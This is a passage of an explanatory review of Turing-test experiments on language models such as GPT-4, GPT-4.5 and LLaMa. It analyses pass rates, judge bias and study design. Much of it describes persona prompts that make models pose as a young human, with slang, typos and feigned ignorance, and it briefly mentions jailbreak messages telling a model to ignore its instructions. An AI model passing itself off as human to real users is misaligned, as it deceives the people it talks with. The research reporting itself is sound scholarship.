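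ELIZA is easy to expose, and judges who notice a program thirty points worse than a person may still miss a difference of five points. Jones and Bergen accept that a critic can always ask for a harder baseline. A program with a mild, known weakness would better test whether a study can detect small differences.

Rahimov and colleagues argue that the check itself went badly, and that something is wrong with an experiment if only about three-quarters of judges can identify ELIZA. The judges' reasons suggest another explanation for at least some of the errors. Several chose ELIZA as the human because it seemed sarcastic or rude, which they didn't expect of an AI system. Something similar may have happened in an earlier public experiment by Jones and Bergen, *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), where ELIZA did better than GPT-3.5 and several versions of GPT-4. A weak program can apparently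 do well if judges no longer associate its particular weaknesses with machines.

### Sensitivity and bias

Judges in a two-party test can lean towards one verdict, so a machine they can't tell from a human won't necessarily score 50%. Its pass rate therefore means little without the pass rate for humans.

*People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) reports a two-party experiment in which judges called human witnesses human 67% of the time, GPT-4 54%, and ELIZA 22%. GPT-4 passed by the researchers' criterion because its rate was not significantly below 50% and ELIZA's was. But judges called real people human significantly more often than they did GPT-4, so they could tell the two apart to some extent.

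Signal detection theory distinguishes between a judge's ability to tell humans from machines and the judge's tendency to favour one answer. It assumes that each conversation gives the judge an impression of how human the witness is, which can be represented by a single number. The impressions from humans form one bell curve and those from machines form another, and in the equal-variance model the two curves are equally wide. The judge says "human" whenever the impression is above some threshold. Sensitivity (*d*′) is the distance between the centres of the curves in standard deviations. Bias (*c*) is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them.

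Writing *z* for the function that turns a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve, the results for humans and GPT-4 give

*d*′ = *z*(0.67) − *z*(0.54) = 0.44 − 0.10 = 0.34

*c* = −½ × (0.44 + 0.10) = −0.27.

The negative *c* means that judges leaned towards saying "human". The positive *d*′ means that they had some ability to tell, though not much.

These figures also allow a rough estimate of GPT-4's win rate in a three-party test, where the judge picks whichever witness seems more human instead of applying a threshold. The difference between two impressions has √2 times the standard deviation of a single impression, so the chance of picking the human is the share of the standard bell curve below 0.34 ÷ √2 = 0.24, or about 59%. GPT-4's expected win rate is therefore about 41%. With roughly 100 conversations for each kind of witness, the 59% could be off by about ten points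 either way. It may also be too low, because pooling judges with different thresholds makes them look less sensitive than they are. The same conversion gives ELIZA an expected win rate of 20%, close to the 23% it had in the later three-party experiment.

The judges' bias alone can decide whether a machine passes. If the judges had been just as good at telling people from machines but more suspicious, and had called real people human only half the time, GPT-4's pass rate would have been about 37%. With 100 conversations, that is significantly below 50%, so GPT-4 would have failed.

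### What the verdict is about

A judge may fail to tell human from machine because the conversations contain no usable difference, or because the judge doesn't notice or understand the difference that is there. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) separated these possibilities in *Beyond pass or fail*, using written answers instead of conversations. People and GPT models read short stories about deception, irony and misunderstandings, and explained what a character was thinking. Each of more than 3,800 human judges then saw one human answer and one machine answer to the same question and had to pick out either the human's or the machine's.

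People asked to pick out the human answer did little better than chance when the other was GPT-5's (*d*′ = 0.27), even though the answers were easy to tell apart by other means. A simple statistical model using twelve features, such as punctuation and typing errors, distinguished them with about 93% accuracy, and GPT-5 had a *d*′ of about 2 when it acted as the judge. Human judges still gave weight to answer length, which had distinguished GPT-4 from people but no longer distinguished GPT-5. The experiment is a limited guide to Turing tests because judges could not ask questions and the models were not told to imitate a person.

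A win rate of 50% depends on the particular group of judges as well as the machine. *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents* (2026) defines a stricter standard, which requires the machine's replies to follow almost the same probability distribution as a person's in every possible context. No experiment can establish that a machine meets this standard, because there are infinitely many contexts to try.

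A judge can compare each witness with a mental picture of how people write and another of how machines write. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures how well a witness fits those pictures, and measures humanlikeness only indirectly. Kabbach argues that judges look for behaviour that seems normal to them, and that what seems normal depends on where and how they have lived. This is a reason to use many judges, although averaging their verdicts won't correct for a mistaken belief that most of them share.

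It also explains why real people often fail. Hayes and Ford mention a human witness in the Loebner contest whom some judges took for a machine because she wrote long, well-organised, informative paragraphs. Jones and Bergen suspect that their human witnesses passed only 67% of the time because people have come to respect AI more. When machines were bad at conversation, any competent reply was a sign of a person, but now a machine could have written it too.

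Scores can therefore change as judges learn, even if the machine stays the same. Kabbach expects language models to become less likely to pass as they improve, because their makers aim for correct and exceptional answers, and a witness that answers too well may not seem like a normal person. He accepts that suitable training could prevent this, and a persona prompt does the same thing with less effort. His argument is more convincing about how a model behaves by default than about what it can do when someone sets it up to pass.

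### Win rates above 50%

GPT-4.5 with a persona prompt won 185 of 254 five-minute games (73%) in the three-party experiment, meaning that judges chose it as the human more often than they chose the real person. Rahimov and colleagues argue that a machine can score at most 50% in a Turing test, and that if judges are right less than half the time, the experimenters have made a mistake.

They raise this about the 54% in the two-party experiment, but it doesn't apply there because real people scored 67%, higher than GPT-4. The objection is stronger against the 73%. Anyone who reversed every verdict in those games would have been right 73% of the time, so something in the conversations did distinguish the machine from the people, and the judges noticed it but drew the wrong conclusion. Zhao and colleagues recorded an extreme case of this with GPT-4 as the judge. When asked to find the human answer,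 it had a *d*′ of −1.11, well below chance, because it took longer answers for human ones when they usually came from the machine.

Jones and Bergen reply that people also differ in how human they seem, so a machine with a high win rate is like an unusually convincing person. If two real people were the witnesses, judges might well prefer the more expressive one, and she could win 73% of her games without being any less human. Hayes and Ford had already made a similar point about the losers, complaining that half of humanity would fail a test in which the judge must always reject somebody.

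The reply holds if the question is whether judges can identify the machine, which is Shieber's criterion. Judges who are right 27% of the time are not doing better than chance. That accuracy doesn't show that the machine behaves like a typical person, and that claim would fail an equivalence test with limits of 45% and 55%. The ranking rule in the Kurzweil–Kapor wager supports the reply, since it sets a minimum for the computer and no maximum.

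A high win rate may also be partly due to weak opponents. Participants got no bonus for correct verdicts, and a bored human witness who gives very short replies is easy to beat. Each person also played too few games as a witness to show whether a 73% win rate is rare or fairly common among people. Jones and Bergen suggest that people might have matched GPT-4.5 if they had also received the persona prompt's instructions. Experimenters could test this by giving those instructions to half of the human witnesses and comparing the machine's win rate against each half.

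## Experiments in which the judge meets one partner at a time

The first large tests of modern language models were two-party tests. These are easy to run because a game needs at most one person online besides the judge. Jones and Bergen add that the verdict doesn't depend on how human a third participant seems. Between 2023 and 2025, the pass rates reported for machines rose from about 40% to 77%, but the judges, prompts and chat lengths changed along with the models.

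### Human or Not

AI21 Labs, an Israeli AI company, ran the biggest of these tests as a free online game. *Human or Not?* (Jannai, Meron and colleagues, 2023) reports that more than 1.5 million people played it in the first month and made over 10 million guesses. A player chatted for two minutes with a stranger or a bot and then guessed whether the partner was human. Messages could have at most 100 characters, and players had 20 seconds to write each one, so each side usually sent only four or five.

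The bots ran on several language models, including GPT-4 and AI21's Jurassic-2, and each had a persona prompt. One persona was Maria, a witty 42-year-old production worker from Rio de Janeiro who made spelling mistakes and was bad at maths. AI21 gave the bots local news and weather, delayed their replies to imitate typing, and programmed some to leave the chat if the other player was offensive.

Players guessed correctly in 68% of games. They recognised 73% of their human partners and 60% of the bots, so the pass rate was 73% for people and 40% for bots. These percentages imply that bots were the partner in roughly 38% of games and that players called about 60% of all their partners human. Someone who said "human" that often at random would have identified 40% of the bots, so the players were about 20 points better than chance at recognising bots. Jannai and colleagues describe the 60% as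 not much higher than chance, but 50% is the wrong baseline here.

Nobody knows much about who these players were. They came because they liked the idea of the game, didn't have to register, and could play as often as they wished. Jannai and colleagues write that players were aware of facing an AI at least half the time, which doesn't fit the 38%, even allowing for rounding. If players expected more bots than there were, they had reason to be too suspicious of everyone, which would lower both pass rates.

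The game also had no separate judges and witnesses. When two people were paired, each was both judging and being judged, and they spent part of their two minutes proving that they were human. Some people posed as bots instead, and variants of "As an AI language model" were among the most common phrases in human messages, but 75% of the players who used such phrases were still recognised as human. Players who reused replies that bots had given them in earlier games fooled their partners more often. Every person mistaken for a bot lowers the human pass rate and makes the bots look better by comparison. The game did not include ELIZA or any other weak program, so it is hard to say how many of the wrong guesses were careless.

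### GPT-4 on a public website

For *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, Jones and Bergen built their own website and fixed several of these problems. One person was the judge, and the other was a witness instructed to convince the judge that they were human. Games lasted up to five minutes, and messages could be up to 300 characters long. They included ELIZA and GPT-3.5 for comparison. The software made judges wait for a machine about as long as recent judges had waited for a person, so the wait did not reveal whether the partner was a machine.

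The participants were unpaid volunteers who had heard about the site on social media. They numbered 1,979 and completed 6,845 games, of which the researchers analysed 4,730. Most of the excluded games came just after the judge had met machines three times in a row, often because no other person was online.

The researchers combined two models with many prompts and settings to make 45 witnesses. The most successful prompt, called Dragon, told GPT-4 that it was young and a little sassy, had found the site through TikTok, typed carelessly in lowercase, and wasn't going to try very hard to prove anything. Dragon passed in 49.7% of 855 games. Human witnesses passed in 66% of their games, ELIZA in 22%, and GPT-3.5 in at most 20%. An early version of the paper, from October 2023, reported 41% for the best GPT-4 prompt and 63% for people, and some sources still cite those figures.

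GPT-4's results depended heavily on the prompt. Dragon was a light edit of a prompt with a pass rate of 39%, and the main change was to make the character less informal. The worst GPT-4 prompt had a pass rate of 6%, from only 18 games. The software gave more games to witnesses that were doing well, so the low scores are the least reliable. A prompt that AI21 had published for Human or Not had a pass rate of 21% in 43 games, about half the average for bots in Human or Not. The difference is probably partly due to longer conversations and to judges being able to concentrate on asking questions.

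Judges identified both machines and people more accurately as they played more games. Dragon, the best machine, played 709 of its 855 games against first-time judges and passed in 51% of those. The published counts imply that it passed in roughly 44% of the other 146 games, against returning judges. Human witnesses passed in 63% of games with first-time judges and about 68% with returning ones. The gap between people and Dragon was therefore about 12 points with first-time judges and about 24 with returning judges. The 44% could be off by eight points either way. Nearly half of the participants left after one game, and those who stayed may have been better judges to begin with.

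Practice can raise a judge's score without making them any better at telling people from machines. The witness was a machine in 83% of the games analysed, so a judge who always answered "machine" would have been right 83% of the time. A regular player could notice this and become more suspicious. But judges also got better at recognising people, and suspicion alone would have made them worse at it, so some of the improvement was probably real skill.

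Using volunteers also caused problems that the researchers couldn't fully remove. Some human witnesses pretended to be machines for fun, which lowered the human pass rate. Others were sitting in the same room as the judge, which raised it. The researchers could exclude only the 11 games in which the judge admitted to knowing the witness. They called their results ambiguous and planned a more controlled experiment.

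### The controlled test of 2024

In that experiment Jones and Bergen chose the prompt, the hypotheses and the criterion for passing in advance. They recruited 500 people through Prolific, paid them $2.50 for about ten minutes, and excluded anyone who had used the public website. Each person played one game. The software randomly made a fifth of them witnesses and divided the rest into four groups of judges, who questioned GPT-4, GPT-3.5, ELIZA or a person for up to five minutes. Jones and Bergen told the judges in the instructions that they would meet a human or an AI at random, and that their goal was to find out which.

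Judges called GPT-4 human in 54% of its games, GPT-3.5 in 50%, ELIZA in 22% and real people in 67%. Each played about 100 games, and the plausible range for GPT-4 was 44% to 63%. Judges who decided that GPT-4 was human were 73% confident on average, so most were probably not clicking at random. But some of their reasons were weak. One judge was completely sure that GPT-4 was a person because it seemed to have taken a while to google Addis Ababa, when the software had delayed the reply. Another was completely sure that a real person was an AI, partly because the replies were slow.

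Random assignment and payment removed most of the self-selection, though people on Prolific still choose to do online studies for money. None of the judges had any practice. If the pattern on the public website holds, 54% is what GPT-4 can achieve against beginners. That is close to the 51% that Dragon achieved with first-time judges.

The share of machines was still a problem. Three in four judges faced a machine, but judges answered "human" in 48% of all games, roughly as they would if they thought the odds were even. They were right about 60% of the time, while always answering "machine" would have been right 75% of the time. Judges who knew the real odds would have wanted more evidence before calling anyone human, and GPT-4 could easily have failed.

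GPT-3.5's 50% pass rate in the 2024 experiment is odd, because it had passed in only 14% of 28 games on the public website with nearly the same prompt. The 2024 experiment used a newer version of the model and different judges, and either could explain the difference. The researchers had predicted that GPT-4 would beat GPT-3.5, but the results did not support this.

### Why 54% was both a pass and a shortfall

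Judges called GPT-4 human 54% of the time, which met the 50% standard that Jones and Bergen had registered. The Decoder, for example, reported the result under the title *GPT-4 passes Turing test*. A stricter standard requires judges to call the machine human as often as they do real people, and GPT-4 fell 13 percentage points short.

The argument for 50% is practical. Jones and Bergen wanted to know whether people can reliably identify who they are dealing with online, and these judges' verdicts were of little use for that. If half of the strangers on a website are people and half are GPT-4 with this prompt, a "human" verdict from such a judge raises the chance that a stranger is a person only from 50% to 55%.

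But the 50% standard doesn't account for the judges' bias, and it is very easy to meet. GPT-3.5's rate was not significantly below 50% either, so the older model would have passed too.

Jones and Bergen had already raised a doubt about the human standard in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, because a machine has to deceive while a person only has to be honest. This is a fair point about how hard the machine's task is, but the human pass rate is still the right comparison for whether judges can tell the two apart.

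In the 2024 version of the paper, Jones and Bergen claim the first robust demonstration that an artificial system passes an interactive two-party test. In the June 2025 version, they preface that claim with "on some interpretations".

### The 77% for GPT-4o

In the later version, which adds Ishika Rathi and Sydney Taylor as authors, Jones and Bergen repeated the experiment with undergraduates as judges. They used the same persona prompt with GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. Judges called GPT-4o human 77% of the time, a figure that is often quoted, and real people human 71% of the time, so the model no longer scored below the humans.

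GPT-4o wasn't clearly ahead of the human witnesses. A six-point lead would need about 400 games for each kind of witness to be statistically significant, and the replication had 111 students judge six games each, split among people, ELIZA and several prompts. The rise from 54% to 77% also doesn't measure the improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, because the judges changed from Prolific workers to students. The students may have had less money at stake or trusted their fellow students more, and the experiment can't separate these effects from the effect of the model.

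The following table compares the four experiments. The last column gives the judges' sensitivity (*d*′), calculated from the two pass rates. A negative value means the machine passed as human more often than the people did.

| Experiment | Judges | Games against a machine | Machine's pass rate | People's pass rate | *d*′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human or Not, 2023 | online players | about 38% | 40% (all bots) | 73% | 0.87 |
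| Public website, 2023 | volunteers from social media | 83% | 49.7% (GPT-4, best prompt) | 66% | 0.42 |
| Controlled test, 2024 | paid Prolific workers | 75% | 54% (GPT-4) | 67% | 0.34 |
| Replication, published 2025 | undergraduates | 67% | 77% (GPT-4o) | 71% | −0.19 |

Better models explain only part of the fall in *d*′. GPT-4 was already among the bots in Human or Not, and much of the gain between the first two rows probably came from a better prompt.

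The 77% is also easy to confuse with the 73% that GPT-4.5 later scored in a three-party test. The 73% is more impressive because the judges of GPT-4o tended to call any partner human. If they had been asked to choose between GPT-4o and a person, the same sensitivity would have given GPT-4o a win rate of only about 55%.

### Where the two-party test stands now

GPT-4o is an old model by the standards of late 2026, so its 77% is weak evidence of how current models would do. Jones and Bergen have since moved to three-party tests. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (2025) disputes earlier claims that a computer had passed, based on a three-party experiment with no time limit, which GPT-4-Turbo failed.

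Researchers still use single-partner tests for more specialised questions. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) describes IMPersona, a system that imitates a particular person using that person's own messages. Judges who know that person chat with one partner and say whether it is human.

The format is also closer to ordinary life online, where people usually deal with one stranger at a time and have no known human for comparison. Jones and Bergen think their pass rates probably understate how often people online would fail to notice a machine, since their judges were looking for one.

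Two-party results are relevant to the Kurzweil–Kapor wager because its judges also give a separate verdict on each witness. But those judges will presumably know that one of their four witnesses is a machine, so they won't have to guess the odds, as judges in all of these experiments did.

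## Experiments in which the judge compares a human and a machine

Language models did badly in the first small three-party tests. In March 2025 Jones and Bergen released a preprint in which judges chose GPT-4.5 as the human in 73% of games. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published a longer version in May 2026, which added an experiment with games three times as long.

### Eugene Goostman and the first language models

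The best-known earlier claim of a pass was made in 2014 for the chatbot Eugene Goostman, and Kurzweil rejected it. The claim came from a University of Reading contest marking sixty years since Turing's death, whose organisers took the 70% in Turing's forecast as the pass mark. *The Imitation Game According To Turing* (Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues, 2025) repeats Copeland's objection that this misread Turing. It would also be a very low pass mark, since ELIZA finished only two wins short of it against the Prolific workers in Jones and Bergen's experiment.

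Eugene Goostman also had the persona of a 13-year-old boy from Ukraine. Copeland suspected that this made the judges more tolerant of the chatbot's limited conversation, since an answer that would sound odd from an adult can seem normal from a child.

Two small experiments with versions of GPT-4 gave much clearer failures. For *ChatGPT-4 in the Turing Test*, Restrepo Echavarria (2025) ran ten games, which Rahimov and colleagues describe as WhatsApp chats of about seven minutes. Judges were right in nine of them and said that ChatGPT-4 gave itself away by seeming more intelligent than the human. Judges who were only guessing would do that well about 1% of the time. But ChatGPT-4's one win in ten games is compatible with any true win rate up to about 45%, so the experiment shows that the judges had an advantage but gives little indication of its size. Giunti's (2025) reply, which has the same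 main title, disputes the conclusion that ChatGPT-4 fails and objects to Restrepo Echavarria's rigid criteria and limited data.

Temtsin and colleagues ran 37 games with GPT-4-Turbo at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, with no time limit. The judge sat in front of two laptops, one for each witness, and at the end labelled one "computer" and the other "human". All but one of the 37 judges were right. The researchers also ran 37 rounds of Turing's man-woman game, in which judges correctly identified the man only 16 times. On Copeland's reading of the scoring, the machine had to fool judges as often as the men did to pass, but it fooled them once, compared with 21 times for the men.

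Jones and Bergen reported that GPT-4 passed a two-party test, but GPT-4-Turbo failed the test run by Temtsin and colleagues, who think the difference is due to lifting the time limit. Their judges did take longer than five minutes, with a median of 12 minutes for games against the machine. The length of a game did not predict whether the judge was right, but judges were wrong in only one game against the machine, so any effect would have been hard to detect.

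GPT-4-Turbo's prompt is a more likely explanation. Its instructions were to pose as a student at the university and make frequent grammatical errors, but also to answer formally, in at most two sentences, and to ask few questions. It also called for a pause before each answer, which a language model can't produce unless the surrounding software delays its messages. A witness who writes short, formal replies and asks few questions sounds a lot like an assistant, and the other instructions probably didn't do enough to hide that.

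### How Jones and Bergen set up their experiment

The participants were 126 psychology undergraduates with an average age of 21 and 158 Prolific workers with an average age of 39. Jones and Bergen ran the undergraduate study first, then used the Prolific study to check whether they would get similar results with other people. After exclusions, they analysed 1,023 games of up to five minutes.

The six machines were GPT-4.5 and LLaMa-3.1-405B, each with and without the persona prompt; GPT-4o without it; and ELIZA. Every judge met both persona-prompted models, either GPT-4.5 or LLaMa-3.1-405B without the persona, and either GPT-4o or ELIZA. The persona-prompted models therefore played about twice as many games as the others.

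The researchers chose the persona prompt and the two main models after an exploratory study of five prompts and seven language models, in which this combination did best. They then measured the win rates in new games, which avoided the exaggeration that usually comes from picking the winner of a small trial. The results are still for the best set-up they had found, and a typical prompt would probably do worse.

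Jones described some of the tuning in Popular Science's *ChatGPT passed the Turing Test. Now what?* He said that one of the main difficulties was getting the model to stop behaving like ChatGPT. It had to write in fragments, as people do when texting, instead of complete sentences. Realistic typing errors were surprisingly hard to produce. A model told to make spelling mistakes puts one in every word, and they don't look like the mistakes of someone who hit the wrong key.

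### The win rates

| Machine | Undergraduate judges | Prolific judges | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% (74 of 107) | 76% (111 of 147) | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% (49 of 108) | 65% (90 of 139) | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26% (14 of 53) | 47% (33 of 70) | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% (18 of 65) | 42% (32 of 76) | 35% |
| ELIZA | 18% (11 of 60) | 27% (20 of 73) | 23% |
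| GPT-4o without persona | 17% (9 of 54) | 25% (18 of 71) | 22% |

The combined rates follow from the counts. The published ones for GPT-4.5 without the persona (36%) and GPT-4o (21%) differ by a point.

GPT-4.5 with the persona prompt did significantly better than 50% with both groups of judges. LLaMa with the same prompt did so only with the Prolific workers.

LLaMa scored 45% against the undergraduates and 65% against the Prolific workers, so the 56% that news reports quote describes neither group well. A gap this large would rarely arise by chance (*P* ≈ 0.002). Jones and Bergen suggest that the undergraduates had more in common with their human witnesses and could ask about campus lunch spots or the latest slang. The undergraduates were also about as old as the character in the persona prompt, so they may have known better how such a person would write. But they did better than the Prolific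 workers against every machine in the table, including ELIZA, which judges can expose without such knowledge. Part of the gap may be that the undergraduates paid more attention.

Poor attention could also explain why both models passed with the Prolific workers even without the persona. Random verdicts raise low win rates, and these judges chose ELIZA as the human in more than a quarter of games. Jones and Bergen do not count these results as a robust pass, because both models clearly failed with the undergraduates.

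The table's win rates of 73% for GPT-4.5 and 22% for GPT-4o are not directly comparable, because GPT-4o never played with the persona prompt. Without it, GPT-4.5 was only about 13 or 14 points ahead. GPT-4o might also have passed with a persona prompt, since its two-party results imply a win rate of about 55%.

Jones and Bergen also report that, without the persona, neither GPT-4.5 nor GPT-4o did significantly better than ELIZA. For GPT-4.5, this is partly because they tested each group of judges separately and had few games in each. With the two groups combined, GPT-4.5 won 50 of 141 games and ELIZA won 31 of 133. That difference would arise by chance less than 3% of the time, though it is small for a large language model against a program from the 1960s.

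### Fifteen-minute games

Five minutes may be too short for judges to find a model's weaknesses, so Jones and Bergen repeated the experiment with games of exactly 15 minutes. In this version, 205 participants from Prolific played 396 games. The median conversation had 22 messages, nearly three times as many as in the five-minute games. OpenAI had since withdrawn GPT-4.5, so Jones and Bergen replaced it with GPT-5, using the same persona prompt.

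| Machine | 5 minutes, Prolific judges | 15 minutes, Prolific judges |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, then GPT-5, with persona | 76% (111 of 147) | 59% (89 of 150) |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 65% (90 of 139) | 56% (84 of 151) |
| ELIZA | 27% (20 of 73) | 17% (16 of 95) |

Both language models passed again, and GPT-5's win rate was above 50% with borderline significance after a correction for multiple tests. Jones and Bergen conclude that time pressure did not explain the original results. The counts support this, since judges given three times as long still chose the machine more often than the person.

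But extra time may have helped the judges a little. LLaMa and ELIZA took part in both experiments, and their win rates were nine and eleven points lower in the one with 15-minute games. Neither drop is statistically significant on its own, but together they are harder to attribute to chance. Within the five-minute limit, judges were also more accurate against LLaMa in games that lasted longer. That evidence is weaker because judges could stop whenever they liked. Against ELIZA, they were less accurate in longer games, presumably because judges who recognized it as a machine stopped early and those who were unsure kept talking. In the 15-minute games, where nobody could stop early, judges who exchanged more messages did no better.

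If the nine-point fall for LLaMa is real, it matters for the Kurzweil–Kapor wager, where each interview lasts two hours, eight times as long as these games. A model with a win rate above 50% after 15 minutes might not keep it there after 120. Two time limits are too few to show whether the win rate would keep falling or level off once judges had run out of ideas.

GPT-5's lower win rate is harder to interpret, because both the model and the time limit changed. Jones and Bergen also chose the persona prompt before GPT-5 existed, so it may have suited the older models better. Jones told Popular Science that the models with good social skills tend to be very large, while smaller models trained to copy them can often match them in mathematics. He added that people believed GPT-4.5 to be one of the largest models. Whatever the reason for GPT-5's result, win rates don't necessarily rise with each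 release, even when benchmark scores do.

### What the judges asked

Most judges chatted. Jones and Bergen sorted the conversations by strategy, with more than one allowed per game.

| What judges did | Share of games |
|---|---|
| Made small talk about daily life or personal details | 61% |
| Asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences | 50% |
| Asked directly whether the witness was human | 19% |
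| Tested awareness of the situation, such as the weather or the game's screen | 13% |
| Tested knowledge or reasoning, including current events | 12% |

Turing's sample questions about chess and arithmetic would belong in the last row. Jones and Bergen think that judges no longer see such abilities as a sign of a person, because computers are now so good at them. The conversations were also so short that a judge who opened with small talk had few questions left for anything else.

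Judges were most accurate when they wrote something bizarre, such as nonsense words or random keystrokes, or tried a jailbreak, a message meant to make a model drop its instructions. Neither strategy was among the most popular. A typical jailbreak tells the witness to ignore everything it has been told so far, which will probably baffle or amuse a person but which a language model may obey. Questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least useful. Jones and Bergen point out that models have learnt from vast amounts of writing about being in love or feeling the wind on one's face, so they can easily imitate such descriptions.

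Ordinary judges who asked about bodily and emotional life in five-minute games did not gain much from it, which counts against Kapor's argument that a machine would fail when asked about such things. A skilled judge with two hours could follow up on answers in ways these judges had no time for, so Kapor may still be right about the wager, but the first answer to such a question is unlikely to show whether the judge is talking to a machine.

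The link between strategy and accuracy doesn't prove that the strategies work, because few judges tried nonsense or jailbreaks, and those who did may have been good at spotting machines anyway. To test the strategies, experimenters would have to assign them to judges at random. The choice of questions explains little of the undergraduates' advantage over Prolific workers. Undergraduates asked more logic and mathematics questions, while Prolific workers more often asked about emotions or tried to get the witness to say something taboo, but undergraduates were more accurate with all but one of the strategies.

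### The reasons they gave

Judges most often explained their verdicts by the witness's writing style (27% of reasons) or the flow of the conversation (23%). They mentioned typing errors, or a witness who kept avoiding questions. Many had only a feeling they couldn't explain, and few cited knowledge or reasoning.

Two kinds of reason were associated with accurate verdicts. The first was how directly the witness dealt with questions, such as when one judge noticed that a witness always answered a question with another question. The second was ignorance, as when judges decided that the human was the witness who made an error or didn't know something any AI system should know. Restrepo Echavarria's judges had similarly identified ChatGPT-4 by noticing that it seemed more intelligent than the human.

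In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, a press release about the study, Bergen says the models won by making the kinds of mistakes a person would make, not by displaying knowledge. The judges' reasons are consistent with this, and they also show how quickly a clue can become useless, because researchers can prompt a model to claim ignorance as easily as to use slang.

### How much of the credit belongs to the prompt

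The persona prompt raised GPT-4.5's win rate by about 37 points and LLaMa's by about 18, so critics can fairly ask how much credit belongs to the models and how much to the researchers who wrote the prompt. Temtsin and colleagues had raised this doubt about the earlier two-party test of GPT-4. They thought its persona strongly resembled Eugene Goostman and suspected that the choice of character had fooled the judges.

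Jones and Bergen reply that every AI system needs some programming or instruction, and that ELIZA also follows rules a person wrote. They add that a developer could train the same behaviour into a model instead of prompting for it, and that this would hardly change what the result means.

These replies are convincing about whether a machine can pass, but less so about what the model can work out for itself. The Kurzweil–Kapor wager allows any software, so whoever enters a machine can give it whatever instructions they like. But the minimal prompt stated GPT-4.5's goal, and the model still lost nearly two-thirds of its games. Bergen made this distinction when he told UC San Diego that the models can appear humanlike but may be less able "to figure out what it would take".

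A harsher version of the objection is that slang and lowercase letters are just tricks. Jones and Bergen accept that the judges' attention to style gives this some support. But they argue that tricks alone can't win a three-party test, because the machine has to seem more human than the real person beside it. This argument depends on the real person coming across as human. If the human witness gives dull one-word answers and the judge goes by style, a machine that writes casually could win without doing anything very difficult.

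An experiment by Rahimov and colleagues gives better evidence that style is not enough. They used Llama 3.2 1B, which has about one four-hundredth as many parameters as LLaMa-3.1-405B, and prompted it to use typing errors, hesitation, slang, sarcasm and personal anecdotes. It won 9 of 31 three-party games with this prompt and 2 of 29 without it. The prompt probably helped, but the model still lost most of its games, so imitating human style seems to require a capable model to succeed. This is only a rough guide, because there were few games and the prompt differed from Jones and Bergen's.

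Jones and Bergen tested only one persona in the main games, an introverted young person, so it is unclear how much the results depend on the character. Such a person can give short, offhand answers and decline to elaborate without seeming suspicious. A model posing as a talkative 55-year-old nurse could not do this as easily. If models can pass only as people who say little, that is a serious limitation for a two-hour interview.

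### Judges with little training and no bonus

The judges were laypeople who earned the same whether they were right or wrong. Rahimov and colleagues object to this. They also object that participants did not have to pass a quiz on the instructions, that participants read the instructions for both roles together, and that they switched between judging and being judged, which may have confused some of them.

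In their own three-party test, Rahimov and colleagues gave each participant a single role with its own instructions and used a quiz to remove people who weren't paying attention. The participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Each earned 50 cents, and the judge and the human witness each got another 50 cents if the judge was right, so the witness had a reason to help the judge, as the woman does in Turing's original game. Conversations had about 14 messages on average, compared with a median of eight in Jones and Bergen's five-minute games.

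Rahimov and colleagues' judges were right in 22 of 31 games against the small model with its humanlike prompt. When other participants talked to the same model in a two-minute test with a single partner, only 18 of 41 recognised it as a machine. Rahimov and colleagues conclude that a better test makes a model much easier to identify. The counts show a significant difference, although the printed test values don't match them. But the two tests differed in length, pay, screening and the presence of a human for comparison, and the experiment can't show which of these caused the difference. It also can't show that GPT-4.5 would fail under stricter conditions, because the model tested was much weaker.

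Rahimov and colleagues also thought that too few judges had identified ELIZA, but in the later 15-minute games judges identified it 83% of the time. This result doesn't show how well the same people would have done with money at stake.

More accurate judging would have overturned some results more easily than others. LLaMa would have failed with the undergraduates if its win rate had been about four points lower. For GPT-4.5 to fail, its win rate would have had to drop below about 45%, which means the judges' accuracy would have had to double from 27% to about 55%. A 50-cent bonus might make judges concentrate, but it wouldn't help them recognize which clues to trust, and the judges of GPT-4.5 mostly trusted the wrong ones.

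People who said they knew a lot about language models, or who used chatbots often, were no better at finding the human. Jones and Bergen take this as a sign that background matters little, but real expertise could have a larger effect, since using a chatbot every day is different from studying how it fails. An expert judge would presumably start with jailbreaks and nonsense, the tactics associated with the most accurate verdicts in these games. None of these passes comes close to resolving Barnett's Metaculus question, which requires experts and two hours of conversation.

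### People who also have to pretend

The human witnesses had no persona prompt, which may have favoured the machines. But the humans could answer honestly while the machines had to give false answers, which may have favoured the humans.

The man-woman games that Temtsin and colleagues ran are relevant to both points because one of the two people also has to play a part. The men who pretended to be women won 57% of their games against women who could tell the truth, so having to lie was evidently not much of a handicap for them.

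Those games also provide the baseline that Turing asked for and Jones and Bergen did not measure. GPT-4.5 at 73% did better than the men, while GPT-5 at 59% and LLaMa at 56% did about as well as they did. The comparison is loose because the men played in New Zealand without a time limit, and with only 37 games their true win rate could be anywhere from about 40% to 73%. But it suggests that judging these models by Turing's comparative standard or by the modern 50% standard would lead to similar conclusions.

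### Repeating the experiment elsewhere

The same researchers ran the 15-minute study, using the same recruitment service, persona prompt and type of interface. The result held in these longer games, but an independent team might get a different result by choosing different prompts or finding more motivated human witnesses. A small Finnish test from 2026 also reported a pass, but it included too few games to add much evidence.

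Other researchers can no longer exactly replicate the 73% result because OpenAI has withdrawn GPT-4.5. LLaMa-3.1-405B is a better candidate, since Meta has published the model for anyone to download. Jones and Bergen have also released their prompts, data and anonymised transcripts. Of all the persona results, LLaMa's win rate with undergraduates came closest to failure, so a larger experiment that offers students a bonus for correct verdicts would be a useful place to start.

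## How judges decide, and who can tell the difference

Judges could question both witnesses, but when one was GPT-4.5 with its persona prompt, they usually picked it as the human. Forecasts about tests with expert judges depend on whether experts would notice something these judges missed.

### The cues in the text and the cues that judges use

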